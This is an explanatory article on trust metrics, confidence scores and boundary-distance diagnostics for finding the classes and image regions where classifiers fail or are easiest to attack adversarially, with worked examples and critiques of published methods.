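# Trust metrics for finding the classes and regions where image classifiers fail and can be attacked

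## What it means for a class or region to be weak

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "automobile". Developers usually judge a classifier by its average accuracy, which is the share of test pictures it labels correctly. A classifier with high average accuracy can still do very poorly on some kinds of picture. For example, the landmark 2018 Gender Shades study by Buolamwini and Gebru showed that vision models for recognising gender made abnormally many errors on images of black women, as d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) recount in *The Spotlight*.

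Such a weak spot matters more when someone is trying to cause errors. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) gives the example of a self-driving car, where an attacker can target a vulnerable class, which might be "human", and ignore the classes that the vision system handles well. Researchers have proposed many measurements, generally called diagnostics, for finding weak spots before an attacker does. Some of these are called "trust metrics".

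### From pixels to a label

A digital picture is a list of numbers. Each pixel of a colour image has three brightness values, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10 is a standard research collection of photographs in ten classes, and each of its 32 by 32 pixel pictures has 3,072 numbers. The classifier is a neural network, which applies many layers of simple arithmetic in sequence. Training sets the constants in that arithmetic through repeated small corrections on pictures with known labels. The second-to-last layer produces a shorter list of numbers, called the network's representation of the picture. In ResNet-18, a common network of modest size, the representation has 512 numbers. The final layer converts it into one score per class, called a logit.

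The scores can be any size, positive or negative. A formula named softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zₖ is the score for class k, and T, the temperature, is a constant that spreads the confidences out or sharpens them (normally T = 1). Suppose a picture of a cat gets scores of 3 for "cat", 2 for "dog" and −1 for "automobile". Softmax gives confidences of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. The label is the class with the highest score, here "cat". The margin is the score for the true class minus the highest score for any other class, here 3 − 2 = 1. A picture whose two highest scores tie is on the decision boundary, the set of inputs where the classifier switches from one label to another.

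Neither confidence nor margin measures how far away that boundary is. Multiplying all three scores by ten raises the margin to 10 and the confidence in "cat" to above 0.9999, but leaves every label and boundary unchanged. The boundary distance is the size of the smallest change to the picture that alters its label. It is in different units from confidence and margin, and an attacker has to change the picture by at least this much.

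### Attacks and their budgets

An adversarial attack is a small, deliberate change to an image that makes the classifier give a wrong label, while a person would still see the original object. The attacker adds a list of changes δ to the image x, and the perturbation budget ε is the largest size δ may have. Most researchers measure size in one of two ways. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single number in the image. *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses an L-infinity budget of 8/255, which lets every brightness value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The L2 size is the straight-line length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An L2 budget of 1 lets the attacker change only one brightness value in a CIFAR-10 picture from darkest to brightest, or shift all 3,072 values by about 4.6 steps each.

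A robustness figure means little without its measure and budget, because a different measure can reverse the conclusion. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on classifiers trained on the same photographs at several resolutions. For the most robust food classifier, the mean squared change per pixel value needed to flip 90% of images fell from 0.000316 at 64 by 64 pixels to 0.0000568 at 400 by 400. The paper concludes that larger images are easier to attack. But the larger image has 39 times as many pixel values, so the L2 length of the change rises from about 2.0 to 5.2, and under a fixed L2 budget the larger images would look safer.

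How an attacker finds δ depends on their access to the model. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines the usual terms. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can calculate how a slight change in each pixel would affect the error. The standard method, projected gradient descent, changes all the pixels slightly to increase the error, brings the image back within the budget if the total change exceeds it, and repeats. Sun and colleagues take ten such steps of 2/255 each for part of their analysis. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the answers, which may be confidences or just labels. These attacks are still practical, since Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, and an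 attacker can also build a substitute model, attack that, and use the altered images against the original. Grey-box attackers have partial knowledge. Few real attackers have white-box access, but testers favour it because it approximates the worst case.

Attackers also differ in whether they need a particular wrong label (a targeted attack) or will accept any wrong label (an untargeted attack). Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that targeted attacks consistently needed larger changes, and that some target classes required much larger changes than others. In practice, though, the attacks could reach every target class from every true class.

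### Three rates and one identity

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the classifier labels correctly. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct images that an attack turns into errors. Robust accuracy is the share of all images that still get the right label under attack. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues define all three (they say "standard" and "adversarial" accuracy for the first and the last), and a short calculation connects them. Take N test images. The classifier labels C of them correctly, and the attack then turns F of those C into errors. So:

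- clean accuracy = C / N
- attack success rate = F / C
- robust accuracy = (C − F) / N

Since (C − F) / N is the same as (C / N) × (1 − F / C), it follows that

**robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)**

The identity is exact if images that the classifier mislabels before the attack count as failures and are excluded from the attack success rate. It does not hold if a tester also attacks those images and counts any that end up with the right label by chance as correct.

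The identity applies to a single class as well as to a whole test set, and it shows that two classes can have the same robust accuracy for different reasons. A class with 90% clean accuracy and a 50% attack success rate has 45% robust accuracy, and so does a class with 50% clean accuracy and a 10% attack success rate. The first class is more vulnerable to attacks, while the second is often misclassified even without an attacker. A diagnostic that tracks clean accuracy across classes can therefore also track robust accuracy, even if it can't predict which correctly classified images an attack will flip.

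An invented test set of 1,000 images, with two classes of unequal size, shows what averaging does.

| Class | Images | Correct before attack | Clean accuracy | Flipped by attack | Attack success rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 900 | 864 | 96% | 216 | 25% | 72% |
| Cat | 100 | 70 | 70% | 56 | 80% | 14% |
| All | 1,000 | 934 | 93.4% | 272 | 29.1% | 66.2% |

The bottom line describes a respectable classifier, and an attacker who works only on cats defeats it four times out of five. The overall robust accuracy is an average of the class figures in which each class counts by its number of images: 0.9 × 72% + 0.1 × 14% = 66.2%. Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026), in *GF-Score*, write out the same decomposition for a different robustness score. Cats make up a tenth of the images, so raising their robust accuracy from 14% to 24% would lift the total by one point.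 (The overall attack success rate is also a weighted average, but there the weights are the initially correct images, 864 and 70, which gives the weaker class less influence still.)

Equal class sizes would not fix this. With 500 images in each class and the same rates, the total would drop to 43%, which matches neither class's rate. A class can also be weak without a shortage of examples. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* reports gaps between classes in both accuracy and robustness even when the training data contain the same number of images for each.

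### Pushed out or pushed into

"Cat is a weak class" can mean that attackers easily move pictures of cats to some other label, or that they easily move other pictures to the label "cat". In the first case cat is weak as a source class, the true class of the attacked image. In the second it is weak as a target class, the wrong class in which the image ends up. A confusion matrix, a table that counts images by true class and by the label they receive, contains both. Suppose a classifier labelled 100 images of each of three classes correctly, and an untargeted attack then produced these labels:

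| True class | Labelled automobile | Labelled cat | Labelled dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automobile | 80 | 12 | 8 |
| Cat | 5 | 25 | 70 |
| Dog | 5 | 45 | 50 |

The rows show source weakness. The classifier mislabels 75 of the 100 cat images, 50 dog images and 20 automobile images, so cat is the weakest source. The columns, excluding correct labels, show target weakness. The classifier wrongly labels 78 images as "dog", 57 as "cat" and 10 as "automobile", so dog is the weakest target.

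Sun and colleagues drew this distinction, and *FERD* (2025) still uses it. For the source side, they either count the images in each class that are still classified correctly after an attack of fixed strength, or average the number of attack steps needed to cause an error. The step count is finer, since it separates a class that fails at the first step from one that fails at the ninth. For the target side, they compare the spread of labels after the attack with an even spread. In a ResNet-18 trained on attacked images from CIFAR-10 (adversarial training, which tends to widen the gaps between classes), the classes that attacked images were most often assigned to also tended to be less robust. Ten classes in one network are limited evidence for a general rule, but there is a plausible reason for the overlap. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021)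 found that classes fall into subgroups whose members are easily mistaken for one another, and two classes that are mistaken for each other will both look weak on either side.

A class can be weak as a target in two senses. Sun and colleagues looked at where images land when the attacker has no preference, while Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues fix a target class and measure how often a small enough change can move images of the other classes into it. These measures can give different results. If "dog" were the nearest wrong label for every image and "frog" the second nearest, untargeted attacks would send everything to "dog" and leave the "frog" column empty, even though an attacker who wanted "frog" might need only a slightly larger change. *Identifying Classes Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (Pan, Ahmed and colleagues, 2019) ranks target classes, which a reader could mistake for the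 classes most in need of protection because the paper calls them "susceptible".

### Three meanings of "region"

Classes are the easiest units to check because every test image has a class label. But a classifier's weaknesses may not follow class boundaries, and researchers use "region" to mean three different things.

A weak region can be a neighbourhood in the network's representation. Similar pictures tend to get similar lists of numbers in the last hidden layer, so one can treat those lists as points in space and search for neighbourhoods where the classifier does badly. d'Eon and colleagues did this with a network that predicts gender from photographs of faces, and one of the neighbourhoods they found consisted of faces in profile, although nobody had labelled the photographs by camera angle. Without such labels, a person must look at the images and work out what they share, if anything.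 Each neighbourhood is also specific to one trained network, and retraining will move it.

A region can also be a group of images that share a nameable attribute. *DEXTER* (2025), a method for describing a classifier's behaviour in words, uses two stock examples: men within the class "blond" in a collection of celebrity portraits, and waterbirds photographed against land. Such groups may sit inside a class or cut across several. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) cites work on skin-lesion classifiers that do badly on melanoma, which is a class, and on darker skin, which is an attribute found in every class. A group defined by an attribute stays the same from one network to the next, but somebody has to think of the attribute first. "Data group" is a convenient term for a set of images defined either by a shared attribute or by closeness in the representation.

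In the remaining meaning, a region is part of a single image, either a set of pixels or a patch. Vassilev and colleagues describe two attacks of this kind that work on physical objects, one using printed eyeglass frames to mislead a face-recognition system and the other using black and white stickers on road signs. The attacker changes a small area as much as necessary and leaves the rest alone. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 would rule out such an attack, so a classifier can do well against faint changes spread over the whole image and still fail against a sticker. An attacker can use a weak data group to choose which images to attack, and a weak image part to choose where to alter them.

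### What a trust metric is, and what it rests on

"Trust metric" has no agreed definition. Some papers use it for a score that rewards confidence in right answers and penalises confidence in wrong ones. They may average this score for each pair of true and predicted classes in a table called the trust matrix. *Holistic Approach to Measure Sample-level Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) uses "trust score" for a number that combines an image's closeness to the decision boundary with the classifier's reliance on coarse, low-frequency content, so that images with low scores can go to a human expert. Because these scores measure different things, one classifier could rank above another on the first and below it on the second.

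It is more useful to sort diagnostics by the kind of evidence they rely on, of which there are four. Some use ordinary images, on the assumption that errors and misplaced confidence without an attacker show where an attacker would succeed. This takes little computation, but the assumption may be false. Others use geometry. Pan and colleagues, for example, measure distances between classes and expect attacked images to end up in a neighbouring class. A third group computes guaranteed bounds. Shah and colleagues average, for each class, a lower bound on the L2 change that could alter a label. A low bound does not prove that a class is weak, since the true distance may be much larger. The fourth group uses actual attacks. AutoAttack, a fixed combination of several methods, is the common standard, and RobustBench is the public ranking built on it. A successful attack proves that the image is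 vulnerable within that attack budget, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that the image is safe because, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, researchers have repeatedly published defences that withstood weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones.

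## Scores built from confidence and errors on ordinary images

The least computationally demanding way to look for weak classes is to run the classifier on ordinary labelled images and study its errors and confidences. This takes one forward pass per image, whereas a ten-step projected gradient descent attack takes ten forward and ten backward passes. To run an attack, the tester must also choose how to measure the size of a perturbation, how large it can be, and which attack method to use, and any of these choices can change the result. Scores built from confidence avoid those choices. They work on any trained classifier that returns confidences, including one available only as an online service, and developers can recompute them regularly to check whether performance is slipping on new data. The results are also easy to read, because each class gets a number between 0 and 1.

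There are two reasons to expect such scores to be related to vulnerability to attack as well. A class's mistakes on ordinary images already count against its robust accuracy. And when a correct label has low confidence, another class often scored nearly as high, so a small shift in the class scores would change the label. The main objection to these metrics is that they don't show whether a small change to the pixels would cause that shift.

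### Trust in a single answer

Wong, Wang and Hryniowski (2020), in *How Much Can We Really Trust You?*, started from two intuitions about people. Someone who gives a wrong answer with great confidence loses trust, and so does someone who gives a right answer hesitantly. They turned these into a score for one picture, called question-answer trust. If C is the softmax confidence in the label that the classifier chose, then:

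- trust = C^α if the label is right
- trust = (1 − C)^β if the label is wrong

The exponents α and β set how strictly the score treats hesitant right answers and confident wrong ones. Wong and colleagues set both to 1 in their experiments, and suggest a larger β for uses such as medical diagnosis, where confident mistakes are dangerous. Here is an invented class of four pictures, scored both ways:

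| Label | Confidence | Trust (α = 1, β = 1) | Trust (α = 1, β = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Right | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Wrong | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Wrong | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Mean | | 0.60 | 0.51 |

With both exponents at 1, the unsure error in the last row gets more trust (0.7) than the unsure correct answer in the second row (0.6). If the classifier had also got the second picture wrong, at confidence 0.3, the class's clean accuracy would have fallen from 50% to 25% while its mean trust rose from 0.60 to 0.625. This makes some sense if a person reviews every uncertain answer, and so catches low-confidence errors, but much less in a search for weak classes. Setting β to 2 fixes this example but not the general problem, because an error at confidence 0.2 would still get 0.64, more than the correct answer's 0.6.

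The anomaly cannot arise with two classes and both exponents at 1. The winning label then has a confidence of at least 0.5, so no right answer scores below 0.5 and no wrong answer scores above it. *Insights into Fairness through Trust* (2020) applied the same metrics to a small network that predicts credit-card default, where the anomaly is less of a concern than in the work on images.

A less visible problem is that the formula, which Wong and colleagues designed to penalise overconfidence, can reward it on any group of pictures that the classifier gets right more often than not. Suppose a classifier is right about 70% of the pictures of some kind. If it gives them all a confidence of 0.7, which is accurate, their mean trust is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If it gives them all a confidence of 1, their mean trust is 0.70. Raising β to 2 lowers the first mean to about 0.52 and leaves the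 second at 0.70. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, does not have this fault because it is a proper scoring rule, as Mattei and Loureiro note in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026), so accurate confidences get the best average result.

### From one picture to a whole network

Wong and colleagues build three further measurements from question-answer trust. The trust density is the distribution of trust values within one class, drawn as a smooth curve. The trust spectrum lists the mean trust for each class. NetTrustScore is the average of the spectrum, weighted by how often each class occurs. In the invented example, the density would show the values 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and the class's entry in the spectrum would be their mean, 0.60.

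The density can distinguish classes or networks that have similar mean trust. For the class "hammer", two of the networks that Wong and colleagues tested had almost identical mean trust, but one had many answers with very high or very low trust, while the other's answers mostly had moderate trust. A developer would want to look for a distinct group of bad failures in the first network and for general uncertainty in the second.

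*Where Does Trust Break Down?* (Hryniowski, Wang and Wong, 2020) added the trust matrix, which has the same layout as a confusion matrix, but each cell holds the mean trust of the pictures with that true class and predicted label. Correct answers lie on the diagonal, and a low value elsewhere means that the network makes that mistake with high confidence. The paper also split the density for a class into separate curves for right and wrong answers, called conditional trust densities. If the two curves overlap, confidence does little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

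The two papers group images by class differently. Wong and colleagues define the trust density over the images to which the classifier gives a particular label, whereas the main example in Hryniowski and colleagues uses the images whose true class is "monitor". Grouping by true class points to weak source classes, while grouping by predicted label points to classes that the classifier confidently predicts by mistake, which is closer to weakness as a target. Anyone who reports a trust spectrum needs to say which grouping they used.

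Wong and colleagues tested four well-known networks on 2,500 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. The figures below for wrong answers are 1 minus the mean confidence reported in the paper.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Mean trust, right answers | Mean trust, wrong answers | NetTrustScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V1 | 64.5% | 0.839 | 0.485 | 0.713 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 66.1% | 0.839 | 0.498 | 0.723 |
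| MobileNet-V2 | 68.7% | 0.845 | 0.507 | 0.739 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 0.887 | 0.435 | 0.776 |

NetTrustScore ranks the four networks in the same order as clean accuracy, so it added nothing for choosing between them. The columns for right and wrong answers are more informative. ResNet-50 is more accurate than MobileNet-V2 but has a lower trust score on its mistakes, 0.435 against 0.507, because it makes them with more confidence. Hryniowski and colleagues concluded that a person or a second system would catch MobileNet-V2's errors more easily. That may be true, but the two scores come from different sets of images. ResNet-50 gets fewer images wrong, and those may be unusually misleading. It is also more confident when it is right, so part of the difference may be that its confidence is generally higher.

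In ResNet-50's trust matrix, "monitor" has the lowest mean trust on the diagonal. The network's correct answers for that class cluster around middling trust, while its wrong answers form two groups, one with very low trust (confident mistakes) and another that largely overlaps with the correct answers. Wong and colleagues had found that "monitor" and "screen" both scored very low in all four networks. The finding is real, but it may reflect the list of labels more than the classifiers, because many photographs of a computer display could fairly carry either label. For the same reason, an attacker would gain little by changing "monitor" to "screen".

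Hryniowski and colleagues ran no attacks, and neither did Wong and colleagues, who mention robustness as a separate property that other researchers had already studied. They offered the metrics as a way to find unreliable answers and decide where to collect more data, so any link between low trust and ease of attack would be the reader's own inference. The metrics remain in use. *Airway Skill Assessment with Spatiotemporal Attention Mechanisms Using Human Gaze* (2025) adopts the whole set and notes that all of them rely on softmax confidence.

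### Confidence beside confusion

A trust matrix hides how often each mistake happens. A single confident error can produce the darkest cell in the table. Robuscope, an online tool from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, avoids this by printing two tables next to each other. One is an ordinary confusion matrix, and the other gives the mean confidence of each type of mistake. (With β = 1, that confidence is simply 1 minus the trust in the corresponding cell of the trust matrix.)

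The difference shows in the tool's sample report, Fraunhofer IKS's *Results of the Robustness Evaluation*, on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 83% clean accuracy. The most common confusion is of cats with dogs, which affects 16.8% of cat pictures at a mean confidence of 68%. The most confident confusion is of dogs with ships, at 90.7%, but it is not among the ten most common, which each affect at least 5.1% of their class. The report strongly advises developers to fix the dog-ship confusion. On frequency alone, the cat-dog confusion looks far more urgent, but the confidence table doesn't show this.

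Robuscope also reports a "prediction stability" for each class, which is the average gap between the two highest confidences. For correct answers it ranges from 0.66 for cats to 0.95 for ships. A large gap doesn't imply that a prediction is secure against attack, though Fraunhofer IKS treats it as a sign of robustness and says that small changes will not much affect such predictions.

### What rescaling does to trust

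Multiplying every class score by the same positive number, which is equivalent to changing the temperature T in the softmax formula, changes the confidences but not the predicted labels or the distances to the decision boundary. Every trust score and stability figure changes with the confidences. Because these measurements can take almost any value while the boundary stays fixed, they are not enough on their own to determine how far away the boundary is.

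Mattei and Loureiro describe the two extremes. As the temperature falls towards zero, the confidence in the winning class goes to 1. As it rises without limit, the confidences become equal, so with K classes each one approaches 1/K. Putting these values into the trust formula (with both exponents at 1) shows how much the result depends on the temperature. If a is the clean accuracy of a class:

- at very low temperature, mean trust = a
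- at very high temperature, mean trust = a/K + (1 − a)(1 − 1/K)

With more than two classes, the second expression falls as accuracy rises. In a ten-class network, a class with 90% accuracy would get 0.18 and a class with 50% accuracy would get 0.50, so the ranking of classes by trust would be the exact reverse of their ranking by accuracy. The same thing happens to the comparison between networks. The outer rows of this table apply the two expressions to the published accuracies, assuming the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes:

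| Temperature | NetTrustScore, ResNet-50 | NetTrustScore, MobileNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to zero | 0.756 | 0.687 |
| As published | 0.776 | 0.739 |
| Very high | 0.24 | 0.31 |

Ordinary networks are less extreme, but they still differ in how inflated their confidences are. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that confidence had become less reliable as networks made fewer errors, and Mattei and Loureiro still describe modern classifiers as accurate but often overconfident. Two networks may therefore differ in trust only because one has more inflated confidences.

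All classes in a network share one temperature, so a lower trust score for "cat" than for "ship" could still mean something even if the absolute numbers are arbitrary. This argument is partly right. With two classes, confidence depends only on the gap between the two class scores, and changing the temperature never alters the order of the pictures by confidence. In *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) likewise say that recalibration typically preserves rankings "at least in the binary case".

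With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change which of two pictures looks safer. Suppose one picture has scores of 2, 1 and −10, and another has scores of 2, 0 and 0. At the normal temperature of 1, their winning confidences are 0.73 and 0.79, so the second looks safer. At a temperature of 2, they are 0.62 and 0.58, so the first looks safer. The first picture has one close rival class and the second has two distant ones, and the temperature determines how much the distant ones count. Averaging over a class adds a complication even when there are only two classes, because the average mixes right answers, whose trust rises when confidences sharpen, with wrong answers, whose trust falls. Mattei and Loureiro give a similar warning that a higher temperature spreads out the confidences for each picture but need not spread out the average confidences over many pictures.

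Using margins instead of confidences makes the within-network comparison more robust. Multiplying the scores by ten multiplies every margin by ten, so the ranking of classes by average margin stays the same, however many classes there are. Someone who can see only the confidences can still recover the margins, up to a constant factor, by subtracting the logarithms of the confidences. Another way to make the comparison more robust is to calibrate the temperature by choosing the value that minimises cross-entropy on a separate set of labelled pictures. Mattei and Loureiro show that there is only one such value as long as the classifier makes at least one mistake on that set. Calibration also makes two networks more comparable, but one temperature cannot correct every class. In the Robuscope sample, the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy is 0.01 for trucks and 0.11 for cats, so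 a low trust score for cats could come partly from poor calibration.

Recomputing the ranking at several plausible temperatures doesn't require running the network again. A class that stays near the bottom at all of them is a better candidate for a weak class than one that ranks there only at T = 1.

These points don't fully support the reply, because a network need not use the same scale for every picture. Mattei and Loureiro mention methods that let a second network choose the temperature for each image. Labels and boundaries again stay the same, but confidence, and even margin, can now rise for one class and fall for another. Standard training also doesn't guarantee that scores for cats and ships are on the same scale. A larger margin means a larger distance to the boundary only if the scores change at about the same rate per unit of pixel change. Trust scores can therefore suggest which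 classes deserve a closer look, but they can't establish that those classes are easier to attack.

### Scores that look past the final confidence

All the trust scores above need the true label of each picture. Related scores estimate whether an answer is right without the true label. Researchers call them post-hoc scores because they work on an already trained network. A developer can average them over a class to get another diagnostic, and several of them avoid the rescaling problem by using more than the final confidences.

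Jiang and colleagues proposed an early version in 2018, which they call simply "the trust score". It compares the classifier's answer with the nearest examples in the training data:

1. For each class, discard the training examples in the sparsest areas, which may be outliers.
2. Measure the distance from the new picture to the closest remaining example of the predicted class.
3. Measure the distance to the closest remaining example of any other class.
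4. Divide the second distance by the first.

If the nearest example of the predicted class is 3 units away and the nearest example of another class is 6 units away, the score is 6/3 = 2. A score below 1 means the image is closer to another class than to the predicted one. The distances can be between raw pixels, the network's internal representations or its final class scores. Rescaling any of these doesn't change the ratio, because both distances change by the same factor.

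On five small non-image datasets, with three kinds of classifier, this score was consistently better than the classifiers' own confidence at identifying right and wrong answers. On images of handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10, Jiang and colleagues found little or no improvement over confidence, and they describe the result on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, as essentially negative. Their theory shows only that a classifier with a high score is likely to agree with the best possible classifier for the data, which may itself be wrong in regions where the classes overlap.

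Harikumar and Rana (2025) revisit the idea for images in *TRUST*. They argue that the 2018 score is sensitive to unfamiliar pictures because it depends on identifying dense regions of training data. Their method instead searches for a small change to the test picture that makes the network as confident as possible in its original prediction. This is the opposite of an attack, because it pushes the picture deeper into its predicted class. The TRUST score is the similarity between the network's representations of the original and changed pictures, measured by the angle between them, so a picture whose representation changes a lot gets a low score.

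On CIFAR-10, Harikumar and Rana kept only the 60% of pictures with the highest scores in each class. Accuracy on these was nearly 100% for every class except "cat", "dog" and "bird", with "cat" the hardest. Many of the low-scoring pictures showed rare poses or had the wrong label in the original dataset. When they set a separate threshold for each class, they could keep about 52% of the test pictures at nearly 100% accuracy, compared with 30% with a single threshold.

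For their tests on larger image collections, Harikumar and Rana chose classes that the network already classified fairly well: those with at least 60% accuracy in TinyImageNet, and 100 classes with 80–90% accuracy in ImageNet. This left out the weak classes that such a method is meant to find. The method is also slow. They ran 10,000 optimisation steps for each picture, which can take several seconds on a data-centre processor, so it loses the speed that made attack-free scores attractive.

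Plain softmax confidence remains hard to beat as a detector of ordinary mistakes. Detectors are usually compared by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) improved on softmax confidence for CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them to text, raising the average AUC over ten specialised datasets from 0.82 to 0.87. In a separate test with a similar model, SigLIP, the gain was large for flowers (0.94 to 0.98) and negligible for pets (0.955 to 0.956).

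Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, found no such gain. Their score, MACS, checks whether an image's pattern across many layers of the network resembles the usual one for the predicted class. On CIFAR-100, MACS reached AUCs of 0.83 and 0.87 on two networks, while plain confidence reached 0.87 and 0.90. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the right answers, MACS did slightly better than plain confidence but still accepted more than half of the wrong ones.

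The ranking of the scores changed when Capelli and colleagues used them to tell attacked pictures from normal ones. Two of the attacks moved pictures only just across the decision boundary, leaving the network with low confidence in the new label, and plain confidence detected these very well (AUC 0.93 to 0.96). The other two, projected gradient descent and a close relative, kept altering the picture until the network was highly confident in the wrong label. Against those, plain confidence had an AUC of 0.50 to 0.56, close to guessing, while MACS had 0.78 to 0.87. These figures are for pictures that an attacker has already altered, so they do not show whether confidence on unaltered pictures can predict which classes are most vulnerable to attack.

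## Distances between classes and to the decision boundary

Geometric diagnostics are meant to measure how far an image is from the decision boundary, which confidence doesn't capture. The classes whose images lie closest to a boundary should be the easiest to attack. This is true by definition for a perfect attacker, so the difficulty is measuring the distance. An exact formula exists for linear classifiers but not for deep networks.

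### The formula for a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant, with separate weights and a separate constant for each class: zₖ = wₖ · x + bₖ. Suppose class i has the highest score for an image and class j is a rival. If an attacker adds a change δ to the image, the gap between the two scores changes by (wᵢ − wⱼ) · δ. A change of L2 length r can shrink the gap by at most r × ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖, where the bars stand for the L2 length of the list of weight differences. The attacker achieves this maximum by moving in the direction that closes the gap fastest. The two scores tie when r × ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ equals the original gap, so:

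**distance to class j = (zᵢ − zⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖**

The boundary distance is the smallest of these values over all rival classes.

Within a single linear classifier, the more confident of two images can be easier to flip, because the length of the weight difference depends on which two classes are competing. For example, an image with a score gap of 2 and a weight difference of length 4 is at distance 2/4 = 0.5 from the boundary, while an image with a gap of 3 and a weight difference of length 10 is at distance 3/10 = 0.3. If no other class matters, their softmax confidences are about 0.88 and 0.95, so the second image is more confident but closer to the boundary. The same numbers could also describe one image and two rival classes, in which case the nearest boundary would be the one with the third-ranked class.

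The formula also avoids the rescaling problem. Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both the gap and the length by ten, so the distance stays the same.

The distance to the boundary depends on how one measures the size of a change. For an L-infinity budget, the gap is divided by the sum of the absolute weight differences instead of their L2 length. Suppose two CIFAR-10 images both have a gap of 2 and a weight difference of L2 length 4, so each has an L2 distance of 0.5. If all of the first image's weight difference is on one pixel value, its L-infinity distance is also 0.5. If the second image's is spread evenly over all 3,072 values, its L-infinity distance is only about 0.009, or 2.3 of the 255 brightness steps. An L-infinity budget of 8/255 is then more than enough to change the second image's predicted class but far too small to change the first's.

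### Estimating the distance in a deep network

In a deep network, the effect of a pixel on the scores varies from one image to another, so no fixed weight difference exists. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, dealt with this by treating the network as linear over short distances:

1. At the current image, calculate how fast each class score changes with each pixel, and use these rates in place of the weights.
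2. Apply the linear formula to every rival class and find the nearest estimated boundary.
3. Move the image to that boundary.
4. Repeat from the new position until the label changes.

The length of the total change is only an upper bound on the boundary distance, because there may be a closer boundary in a direction that the method didn't try. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that DeepFool is greedy and may miss the smallest change. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) still uses attacks to get upper bounds, and notes that more effective attacks take more computing time.

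A crude attack can badly overestimate the distance. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step that moves every pixel value by the same amount ε, up or down, in whichever direction increases the error. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average change that DeepFool needed was 2.3% of the image's own L2 length, compared with 12% for FGSM. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the figures were 0.19% and 4.7%. Part of this difference arises because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used the same ε for every image, the smallest that made the network misclassify 90% of them, so the images that were easiest to fool were changed much more than necessary. Even so, a class could look safe only because the attack was poor at finding its nearest boundary.

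Boundaries beyond the nearest one also matter. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) searched for several adversarial directions per image in two ResNet-50 networks, and found that the length of the change grew less than proportionally with the number of directions. Two images with the same boundary distance can therefore differ in how many directions lead to an error when slightly larger changes are allowed. An attacker with limited access to the model would probably find the image with more such directions easier to attack.

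### Class distances and the adversarial map

Pan and colleagues took a shortcut. Instead of measuring how far each image is from a boundary, they measured how far apart the classes are, on the hypothesis that an attack moves images into a neighbouring class. They wanted to predict weak target classes, and compared four measures:

- **t-SNE distance.** The t-SNE method draws all the images as points on a flat map, trying to keep similar images together. The distance between two classes is the distance between the centres of their points.
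- **Euclidean distance.** This is the ordinary straight-line distance between class centres, without flattening.
- **Euclidean cosine distance.** This multiplies the Euclidean distance by a factor that depends on the angle between the two centres. In the printed formula, the factor is the cosine of a number that is already a cosine, so for data without negative values it only ranges from about 0.54 to 1.
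- **Hopping distance.** This counts the steps from an image to another class through a chain of nearest neighbours.

To compute the hopping distance, the algorithm first lists the nearest neighbours of every image. It then starts from one image, collects its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on, counting the rounds until it reaches the other class. If a cat picture has only cats as neighbours, but one of those cats has a dog among its own neighbours, the first picture is two hops from "dog". Averaging over images gives a distance between classes. Hops are shorter where images are densely packed, so two classes with many similar examples can be more hops apart than two sparse classes separated by the same straight-line distance.

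The paper describes measuring these distances in a space with one dimension for each input feature. On that reading, the classifier affects the distances only through the labels it predicts, so two networks that predict the same labels would have the same class distances even if their decision boundaries were in different places.

Pan and colleagues then define a "forbidden distance", beyond which an attack cannot succeed, and estimate it from the average hopping distance in the training data. The adversarial map is a network diagram that links two classes if the distance between them is at most the forbidden distance. To rank the target classes, they divide each source class's probability of error among the classes linked to it, giving nearer classes larger shares, and then add up the shares each target receives. They call the k classes with the highest totals "susceptible".

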